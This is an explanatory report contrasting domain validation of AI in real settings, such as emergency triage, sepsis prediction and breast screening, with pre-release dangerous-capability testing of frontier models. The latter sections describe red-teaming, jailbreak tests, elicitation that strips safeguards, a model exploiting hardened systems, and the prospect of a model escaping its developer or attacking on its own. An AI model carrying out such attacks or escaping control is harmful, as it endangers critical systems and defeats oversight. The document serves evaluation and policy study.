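# Testing AI in its intended use and testing it for dangerous capabilities: what each mandate requires and what each can detect

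## Two meanings of testing an AI system

Testing an AI system means running it on chosen tasks under known conditions and comparing the results with a standard. A testing mandate is a legal or official requirement to do this, and it specifies who must test, when and for what. Two groups want such mandates, but they have different tests in mind. Critics of unreliable AI want evidence that a product works where people will depend on it, such as in a clinic or a benefits office. People who worry about catastrophe want the most capable models tested before release to find out whether they could help someone cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon.

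Both groups are often concerned with the same software. The leading AI products run on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which companies sell without a fixed purpose. Suppose a company, the developer, trains such a model. Some weeks before the release, a team of evaluators wants to know whether the model could help a novice, a person with no specialist training, do something catastrophic. A hospital wants to use the same model to sort emergency patients by urgency as they arrive, which would make it a deployer, an organisation that puts a model to use on real tasks. The hospital and the evaluators will each say that they tested the model, but they will have done very different things and, strictly speaking, tested different objects.

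### The model and the system around it

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. It defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface, so that people can use it. Testing requires a broader definition that also includes the written instructions the model receives, the tools it can operate, the people who use it and the place where they work, because a change in any of these can change the result.

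An experiment with 1,298 members of the British public shows how much users affect an AI system's results. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each participant medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the group without them.

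In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The model mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and a current one might ask better questions. But nobody could have found these failures by testing the models alone, because the models did very well on their own.

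An AI system also includes its safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards in those areas, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. A tester who asked both the same question about viruses could get a refusal from Fable and a full answer from Mythos, so neither result alone would describe the underlying model.

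### What the hospital needs to know

The hospital must triage patients, or sort them by urgency, when there are more than staff can see at once. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* gives the usual terms for the two ways a system can get this wrong. Undertriage rates a patient as less urgent than they are and risks a late response to a life-threatening illness, while overtriage uses scarce staff and beds on people who could have waited, which lengthens the queue for everyone else. The hospital needs to know how often each error happens among its own patients when its own nurses read the system's output. Measuring this is domain validation, which tests whether an AI system performs well enough in the particular setting where it will be used. Regulators of medical products do something similar when they judge a product against its intended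 use, meaning the purpose, users and conditions for which the maker offers it.

Running an AI system on old records is an inexpensive way to begin testing it. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models on 39,375 past cases from a university hospital in Thessaloniki. All the models received the same fixed instructions, and the researchers compared their answers with the urgency grades that physicians had assigned at the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the best model, DeepSeek, scored 0.467, which the researchers class as moderate. All seven tended to overtriage, meaning they rated cases as more urgent than the physicians had. DeepSeek also gave unusably formatted answers in 9.6% of cases, more than any other model, and the researchers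 excluded those cases from the comparison, although a working emergency department would still have to triage those patients.

Comparisons with old records also cannot show whether staff would have followed the models' advice when it was wrong, or whether anyone would have been better off, because no nurse acted on that advice. To learn this, the hospital needs a prospective trial, in which researchers choose their questions and measures before observing new cases. For example, they might decide to count the critically ill patients whom the system places too low in the queue. The strongest version is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns participants by chance to use or not use the system, so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to it.

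Such trials of language models now exist. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomised the 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma, who do much of the work of doctors there) rather than the patients, because an officer who used the assistant for some patients might apply its suggestions to others. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate slightly favoured the assistant, but the difference could have been due to chance. Officers with the assistant wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans, so an evaluation based only on paperwork would have been more favourable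 than one based on patient outcomes.

Advocates of this kind of testing usually want audits as well. An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system conforms to relevant standards, policies or procedures. The organisation itself or an independent outsider may carry it out. In the hospital, an auditor might check that the version in use is the one that went through the trial, and that nurses can overrule it.

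### What the evaluators need to know

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dangerous capability is a potential. Whether harm follows also depends on where the model is deployed, what the user intends and what filters are in place between the user and the model.

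The evaluators therefore start from a threat model, a description of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. Jin and colleagues assume an attacker who has a general scientific education but no expertise in the field and no laboratory, and who can question a commercial model as often as he likes. A trained virologist would require a different test, because help that would greatly improve a novice's chances might be useless to an expert.

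The evaluators then choose the tasks. Unlike the hospital, they cannot use the real task, because they cannot ask anyone to build the weapon. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how a government team uses harmless proxy tasks in place of the dangerous ones and asks specialists to confirm that they are a fair substitute. To imitate an inexperienced attacker, testers can take their questions from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. They run large automated sets of questions first because these are quick, then use slower methods if the answers look worrying.

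In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model or system fail or behave harmfully. Specialists at the AI Security Institute either lead a model through the set steps of a criminal scenario or give it a broad aim and see how far it gets. The work is laborious, and they usually run each scenario only once.

The other is a study of uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. A model that repeats what any library holds may score well on an examination but give no uplift. The best way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, of the same design as the Kenyan one, in which some people have the model and others do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public trial of this sort, on novices doing laboratory work. Both groups therefore use randomised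 trials, but they differ over what the trial should measure and whether its participants represent patients and clinicians or would-be attackers.

A test result matters once it crosses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires added safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with added safeguards in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

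### Average performance and the most a model can do

The hospital wants to know how well the system performs in ordinary use. It should test the product it will buy, with the standard settings and the safeguards on, and average the results over the kinds of patients it actually treats. Making a special effort to get better answers would make the results unrepresentative, because nurses on a night shift won't make that effort.

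The evaluators want exactly that effort. They call it elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best possible performance. They may rewrite the question many times, train the model further on the task, break its safeguards, or connect it to software that lets it search the web and check its own work. OpenAI's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length, calls for the highest settings, the best supporting software available and, for these tests, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds. A hospital would never use that version, but the evaluators use it because a determined attacker might find a way past the refusals.

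A model can be too unreliable for its intended use and still have a dangerous capability. Suppose it gets a hard task right on one attempt in twenty. It is useless for triage, but an attacker who can try twenty times and recognise the right answer has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. A novice might not recognise the right answer, which is one reason to run uplift studies with real people. Now suppose the model is right nineteen times in twenty. That is enough for evaluators to conclude that it has the ability, but a hospital using it to triage 200 patients a day can expect ten mistakes a day.

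The measures also differ in what a tester can conclude from them. With enough cases, a hospital can estimate an average and say how far off the estimate is likely to be, though only for the system it tested. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 did best of three models on questions about breathing problems and that all three rated some urgent cases too low, but it limits its findings to the prompts, configurations and interfaces that its researchers used. A maximum is harder to establish, because someone may later find a prompt or tool that produces a higher result. Similarly, the worst behaviour a tester finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, according to the Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research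 Priorities* (2026). The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

### Who asks for which test

Calls for domain validation come mostly from people who study AI in particular professions, especially medicine, and from researchers on measurement and accountability. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that today's leaderboards, benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and audits cannot give assurance about how a system will perform in different fields or for different groups of users. They take as models medicines, aircraft and cars, which are tested before sale and tracked afterwards through reports of harm. The main supporters of dangerous-capability evaluations are researchers on catastrophic risk, government bodies such as the AI Security Institute,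 and the companies that train the most capable models.

The two groups overlap, though. Weidinger and colleagues include staff of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who also helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*, on the emerging risks of the most capable AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an assessment must cover the configured system and its operating conditions as well as the model's performance. A critic of hospital software would say the same. Some documents explicitly call for both kinds of test. The Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which brought together more than 100 participants from 13 countries in May 2026, called for researchers to draw out dangerous capabilities and for field tests that begin small and controlled and then widen, as drug trials do. The European Union's AI Act contains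 requirements of both kinds.

A legislature that can afford only one of the two tests, or a regulator that must decide what a pass entitles a company to do, has to know which failures each test can detect. If the hospital's trial runs for a year and goes well, none of its patients or nurses will have asked the system how to grow a pathogen. The evaluators may also find nothing alarming, but they will not have checked whether the system underrates chest pain in patients who describe it vaguely. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests, which examine whether the model behaves as intended, does not establish reliability across settings. The choice between the two mandates, or the case for having both, depends on whether either test would reveal the failures that the other is meant to find.

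## The case for proving that AI works where it will be used

People who want AI tested in its intended use argue that many products companies and governments already rely on don't work. Michigan's MIDAS system, which looked for fraud in unemployment claims, falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the people it flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Raji, Kumar and colleagues, researchers at three universities and the American Civil Liberties Union, opens with his case.

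Raji and colleagues argue that people who debate AI policy take it for granted that the AI does its job, and go straight to asking whether it is fair or might be misused. They call this the functionality assumption. Auditors of hiring software, for instance, mostly check whether it selects applicants from protected groups at a rate at least 80% of that for others, and rarely check whether it can predict who will be good at the work.

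If a product works, a regulator has to weigh its benefits against its harms, and people will disagree about how much each should count. There is little to weigh if it doesn't work, and Raji and colleagues think such a product should not be on sale. Existing law is also easier to apply when the complaint is that a product doesn't work as claimed. The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can act against a misleading claim about a product without showing that the seller meant to deceive anyone. Suing over an injury is harder, and when Raji and colleagues published their paper, no American plaintiff had won a product liability verdict over defective software.

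The same reasoning led Raji and colleagues to dismiss some of the fears behind dangerous-capability evaluations. They called the worry about losing control of highly intelligent AI extremely premature, because a system has to work before it can work too well. That part of the argument is less convincing now that companies are adding safeguards to models that might help novices develop biological weapons. But a model that is good at virology may still be bad at sorting benefit claims, so the case for domain validation doesn't depend on AI being weak in general.

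### How products fail

Raji and colleagues studied what goes wrong in practice, starting from a database of more than 800 incidents that journalists had helped compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which someone had presented the technology as AI or data-driven and its failure had caused the reported harm. They sorted these by cause into four main classes.

Some AI products are designed to do something impossible. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face, although there is no plausible link between the two. Other products lack the data they need. Software that forecasts where crimes will happen needs accurate records of where crimes occur, but police records also depend on which victims come forward and which streets officers patrol. More testing can't fix these products, but a rule requiring sellers to state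 what their product measures, and to show that it measures it, would expose the problem early.

Engineering failures occur when the task is feasible but the developer does it badly. In 2011 Idaho began building a formula to set how much public medical assistance people with developmental disabilities could receive. Some people's allowances then fell sharply, and when the ACLU asked how the state had calculated them, it learned only that the formula was a trade secret. A lawsuit forced the state to disclose it. The developers had thrown out two thirds of their historical records because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense, then built the formula on the rest. Appeals did not protect people from bad results, because the staff who reviewed them thought they lacked the authority and expertise to question the formula's output.

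Other failures appear only after deployment. Facial recognition depends heavily on the quality of the photograph the user submits, and the Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their searches in one year. A developer who tested the same software on good photographs would not have seen the problem.

The remaining class is failure of communication, in which the seller gives buyers a false idea of what the product can do. The ACLU used Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, to compare members of the US Congress with police mugshots and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should set the software to report only matches with at least 95% or 99% confidence. But its marketing had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police customer said it had not known it needed to change the default.

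Raji and colleagues selected these cases because they were failures, so the collection can't show how often deployed AI fails. Many of the systems were also simple by today's standards, and some of the benefit formulas involved no machine learning. The cases are better evidence of how failures escape notice. In Idaho and Las Vegas, somebody could have found the fault by examining the data or watching the product in use, but nobody was required to do either.

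### What a benchmark score leaves out

Weidinger and colleagues give several reasons why a high score on a standard set of questions isn't enough for a buyer. A benchmark tests outputs in certain contexts, and the result can change with different users or subject matter. Generative AI adds to the problem because the same input can produce different outputs, and because developers leave its range of uses open, so it is hard to define what a test should measure. Most tests also leave out the user. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it, and fewer than 10% considered the wider setting.

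A high score on a test can be misleading even about the skill the test is named for. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study of six leading models that read both text and images. The models often answered medical questions correctly after the researchers removed the images the questions were about, and they changed their answers after trivial changes to the wording. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more reliable, but a hospital would still need to know whether a product was reading the scan or guessing from the question.

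Weidinger and colleagues want testing to go in stages, with results from real use used to revise the earlier tests. Suppose a model writes code that runs correctly, but monitoring shows that users often misunderstand it and apply it wrongly. Testers could then measure how readable the code is as well as whether it runs. Weidinger and colleagues accept that nobody can test every use, and suggest starting with the riskiest settings, such as medicine, law, education and finance.

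The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar proposal to the US Senate, where he had testified in May 2023. His *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023) recommends "something analogous to clinical trials for new medicines" for large-scale deployments of new AI systems. A company would have to present a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough to release. Outside experts would evaluate the system and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small releases for research would need little more than registration, and scrutiny would rise with scale. Marcus also wants audits after release and a regulator that balances risks against benefits, like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines and medical devices in the US.

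Under this proposal, how closely a system is scrutinized depends mainly on how many people it reaches. That suits a chatbot with millions of users, but it could miss Idaho's formula, which seriously harmed a small group in one state. Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting from the riskiest settings, which would catch it. Any law of this kind has to specify whether scrutiny depends on a system's reach or on the risk of its setting, and whether a company must prove a benefit or only show that its product is not dangerous.

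### Old records and other hospitals

Medicine has the most developed sequence of tests, and tests of software that predicts sepsis show what the early steps can find. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Doctors need to treat it quickly but often can't tell at first whether a patient has it. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which also sells a product that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff.

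Developers usually begin with a test on old records, known as a retrospective test. Epic developed and tested the first version of its sepsis software on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the software gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking 1. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

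A retrospective test can show that the records contain a usable signal, but not whether the signal will hold for other patients or whether the developer chose the right thing to predict. External validation, in which someone else tests the software at another site, can reveal both. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) describes such a test by a University of Michigan team, which used records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 of the university's patients.

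The AUC was 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the software missed 1,709 of these (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 stays, nearly one in five. Only 843 of the stays with alerts, about 12%, involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with the condition. The software also added little to what doctors already knew, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

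Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The software was in effect predicting that a doctor would recognise sepsis, at about the time the doctor did. The Michigan team used clinical criteria instead and left out scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. But a hospital buys the product to find patients its doctors would otherwise miss, and a test that uses Epic's definition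 can't measure how well it does that.

One external validation still covers only one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the same software have produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the software did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. So a hospital with many cancer patients would have learned little from a good result at a hospital with few.

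### Silent running and live use

Both of these tests use complete records, which a working hospital doesn't have. In silent running, the software scores real patients as they arrive, but staff don't see the scores. This can show whether information reaches the software in time to be useful. Epic's second version, released in 2022, can't give a reliable score in the first hour of care unless the patient's blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it before the software could give a reliable score, compared with about 10% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The difference depends partly on how quickly each hospital draws and processes blood, which is unrelated to the quality of the model.

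*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version of the model sent live alerts while the old one ran silently in the background. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases, then examined the other results at that threshold.

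| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUCs were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests, so a developer's figures can hold up. But a hospital still couldn't use another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's score of 37 as its threshold, it would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases. Although MetroHealth had the best AUC, four out of five patients flagged there did not have sepsis, because sepsis was rare among its patients. All four sites had adjusted the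 model to their own past patients before using it, so the results don't show how well it would work at a hospital that skips this step.

Live alerts can make a sepsis warning system look more accurate than it is. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to count as a case and the alert will look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed since the new version arrived, which is reassuring but doesn't exclude the effect. They would have preferred to avoid the problem by running both versions silently, but couldn't because the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients.

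### A randomised trial in breast screening

Silent running can't show what staff will do with the output, or whether patients will be better off. Wong and colleagues say they did not design their study to measure deaths or other outcomes. Researchers need a randomised trial to measure those, and the best example so far is MASAI, a Swedish study of AI in breast cancer screening.

In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and radiologists are scarce. According to Lund University, the software in the trial gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them. Researchers could have tested the marks on old scans with known results, but they could not have used those scans to find out whether one radiologist with the software would miss cancers that two without it would catch.

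*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without the software. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. Screening misses these cancers by definition, so researchers can count them only by waiting for later diagnoses.

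The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. Before looking at the results, the researchers had decided to accept the new method if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than under standard screening. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the method narrowly passed. The trial did not establish a reduction, because the interval also includes an increase of 18%, but ecancer wrote that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

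Other results were clearer. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Earlier analyses of the trial found that the software cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). A health service that has two radiologists read every scan now has good evidence that it can cut their workload without harming patients. The trial doesn't show whether fewer women will die, or what would happen in a country where one radiologist normally reads each scan.

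MASAI also shows that trials can support the case for AI, so calling for them need not be a way of opposing it. Before MASAI, a sceptic could reasonably have suspected that the software would make radiologists careless. The Kenyan trial described earlier was less welcome to the software's developers, because better notes and treatment plans did not clearly improve patients' outcomes. In both trials, researchers had to follow patients to learn what effect the software had.

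### Monitoring and the evidence from recalls

Even a large trial covers a limited group of people for a limited time. Monitoring continues after release, and can detect harms too rare to show up in a trial, uses nobody planned, and gradual changes in performance as patients and practices change. Regulators use the term post-market surveillance for monitoring that collects and studies reports of harm. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of covid vaccines. Reports to a US database helped reveal inflammation of the heart muscle in some recipients, and health officials then issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

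Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market without a trial. Their makers use a route called 510(k), which requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) summarises the result. Recalls, in which a maker corrects or withdraws a faulty device, give some indication of how these devices perform in use.

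*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. According to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, of 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 had been involved in 182 recall events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delay or loss of function. The study's lead author, Tinglong Dai, said that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials, according to MedTech Dive. One of the researchers, quoted by Tobey and colleagues, said that when AI hasn't been tested on people, the people it is used on become the test.

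Dai's point about the vast majority is weaker than it sounds, because if most devices on the market have had no trial, most recalled devices will have had none either, even if trials make no difference. The comparison between validated and unvalidated devices is better evidence, and Ren and Caiani (2026) found something similar in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They studied 903 devices and linked missing information about clinical studies to a higher chance of recall. They also made a very uncertain estimate that recall rates were higher for devices that people had used incorrectly, the sort of problem that appears only with real users.

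Neither study can show that validation would have prevented the recalls. Companies that skip clinical studies may be careless in other ways, and widely used devices attract more reports. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm Lee and colleagues' numbers. Some of the faults may also have been ordinary software bugs that engineers could have found without testing on patients. But because so many recalls came within a year, many of the faults were probably present at release, and a study before then might have found them.

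### Cost and delay

Opponents reply that testing also harms people by making them wait for products that would benefit them. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a leading model could do more harm than holding back a medicine, since the delay could slow progress across the economy. It adds that large companies can afford lawyers and compliance teams, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot.

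This is a serious objection to making a general-purpose model wait for approval, and it applies to Marcus's proposal. It is weaker against domain validation, which applies to one use at a time. A hospital can spend a year testing a triage system while programmers, translators and other hospitals' billing offices keep using the same model.

The delay also depends on which step a law requires. The Michigan team tested Epic's software on records the university already had. Silent running takes some technical work but doesn't expose patients to the software's mistakes. Randomised trials are much slower. Almost five years passed between MASAI's first participant and its final results. If the software finds as many extra cancers elsewhere as it did in Sweden, every screening programme that waited for those results missed cancers it could have caught. But half of the women in the trial had the benefit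 of the software from the start, and the first workload results came out in 2023. A health service that can't introduce a product everywhere at once loses little by choosing at random who gets it first.

The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, accepts that some validation before sale is necessary but warns against delaying life-saving devices and against imposing costs where variable output does no harm. It favours targeted surveillance after release. Surveillance works well when a product visibly breaks but is much worse at detecting omissions, because a nurse can't report an alert that never appeared, and a patient with undetected sepsis looks like any other patient who got worse. Hundreds of hospitals were using the first version of Epic's sepsis model when the Michigan team published its results, and the team had to compare the model's output with patients' records to show how many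 cases it missed.

Some people who favour more evaluation doubt that trials are the right kind. Stanford Medicine (2025) argues that traditional trials suit AI tools badly, because the tools can change as they learn from new data and depend on each hospital's staffing and routines. Sean Khozin, who heads a cancer research organisation, disagrees. In *AI in Drug Development* (2025), he recommends trials with rules for updating the model along the way, and trials that run within routine care. He would also match the evidence to the claim, so that a company promising to transform treatment would have to prove more than a company offering a modest aid. A tool for drafting appointment letters would then not need a trial as demanding as MASAI.

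Local testing is hardest for small hospitals, which may have nobody able to do it. Tobey and colleagues describe one remedy, a Health AI Partnership network in which better-equipped centres help local organisations evaluate their tools. Cheaper forms of testing still require money and computing time. According to Weidinger and colleagues, running one broad benchmark on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours on specialised processors for the others, and the results would not have been enough for any particular hospital to decide whether to buy a tool.

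As a compromise on delay, Dai has suggested that regulators could either require proper human studies before sale or grant approvals that expire unless the evidence shows that the product works (news release quoted in Optometry Times, 2025). The second option would let a good product start helping people while researchers collect the evidence. But if the evidence fell short, the regulator would have to withdraw a product that hospitals had built into their routines. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis software.

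## The case for testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release

The conditional approvals that Dai suggested for medical devices would let a regulator withdraw a product that turned out not to work, which would stop most of the harm. Advocates of dangerous-capability evaluations think this approach is inadequate for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The harms they fear, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack that shuts down a country's power grid, are so large that nobody could accept letting even one happen in order to learn that a model is dangerous. Advocates also doubt that a developer could always recall a model after releasing it.

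A released model is hardest to recall when its developer has published the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then keep a copy and remove its safeguards. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can cut off access, but it can't take back what people have already made with the model, and someone might steal the weights. Developers already don't control all access to their models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency, attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software that criminals combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to AI models without permission.

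Developers also don't know what a frontier model can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then, as *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out. The model's abilities come from training, and engineers don't program them one by one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called predicting a model's abilities before training "a fun guessing game". Supporters want testing to begin during training because someone could steal a dangerous model, or it could escape from its developer's computers.

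### From threat model to decision

OpenAI went through most of the procedure with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI feared a cyberattack, either by a criminal using the model or by the model itself.

Evaluators begin with a threat model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that building one often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods, which is one reason to involve governments.

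Evaluators also need a capability threshold. OpenAI has two for cyberattacks, High and Critical, and its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so someone has to judge. AISI's long-term aim is for evaluators to decide in advance which test results would put a model over the threshold.

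To get some warning, evaluators look for a precursor ability, which a model should acquire before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart, for example, say a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a backdoor. A developer that finds the precursor is supposed to stop development or deployment until it has taken enough precautions for the dangerous ability that may follow.

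The evaluators then choose proxy tasks, the harmless substitutes described earlier. In a common cybersecurity task, they hide a string of characters, called a flag, in a simulated computer system and ask the model to find it. A computer can mark the result, and the evaluators can make the task as long or difficult as they like.

Elicitation, the next step, can produce errors in both directions. Evaluators who put in too little effort will underestimate the model, and those who refine their methods on the same tasks they later use for the test will overestimate it. AISI therefore keeps separate tasks for practice and for testing. It also has to work quickly before a release. Its automated tests take a few days, while the slower methods it uses after a worrying result take a week or two, or several weeks at their most thorough, when they can include trials with human participants. When AISI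 described this system, it did not know how often the quick tests would miss something that the slower ones would find.

Evaluators then compare the results with the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't reveal how far a model's ability exceeds the test, and OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. Specialists then had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it succeeded against both.

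On August 7, before it had all these results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1 it announced that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. It also said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It released Astra on September 3.

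OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards once Astra crossed the threshold, but still released it. It limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, first to a small group of testers and later to people who defend computer systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have all published frameworks of this kind, says developers must weigh such benefits to defenders, because the ability to find a flaw can help people repair it as well as exploit it.

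### Testing with safeguards on and off

Evaluators first test a model with its safeguards off because an attacker might get past them or steal the weights. The results determine how strong the safeguards have to be. Evaluators then turn the safeguards back on and test whether they are strong enough.

OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with a set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do what its safeguards forbid. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests for help with cyberattacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About one in twelve still got past Astra, and a determined attacker will try more than once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate software to detect abuse in users' requests and the model's actions, and it sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. The refusal rate measures only one of these safeguards, so a regulator can't infer from it how often an attack would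 get past all of them.

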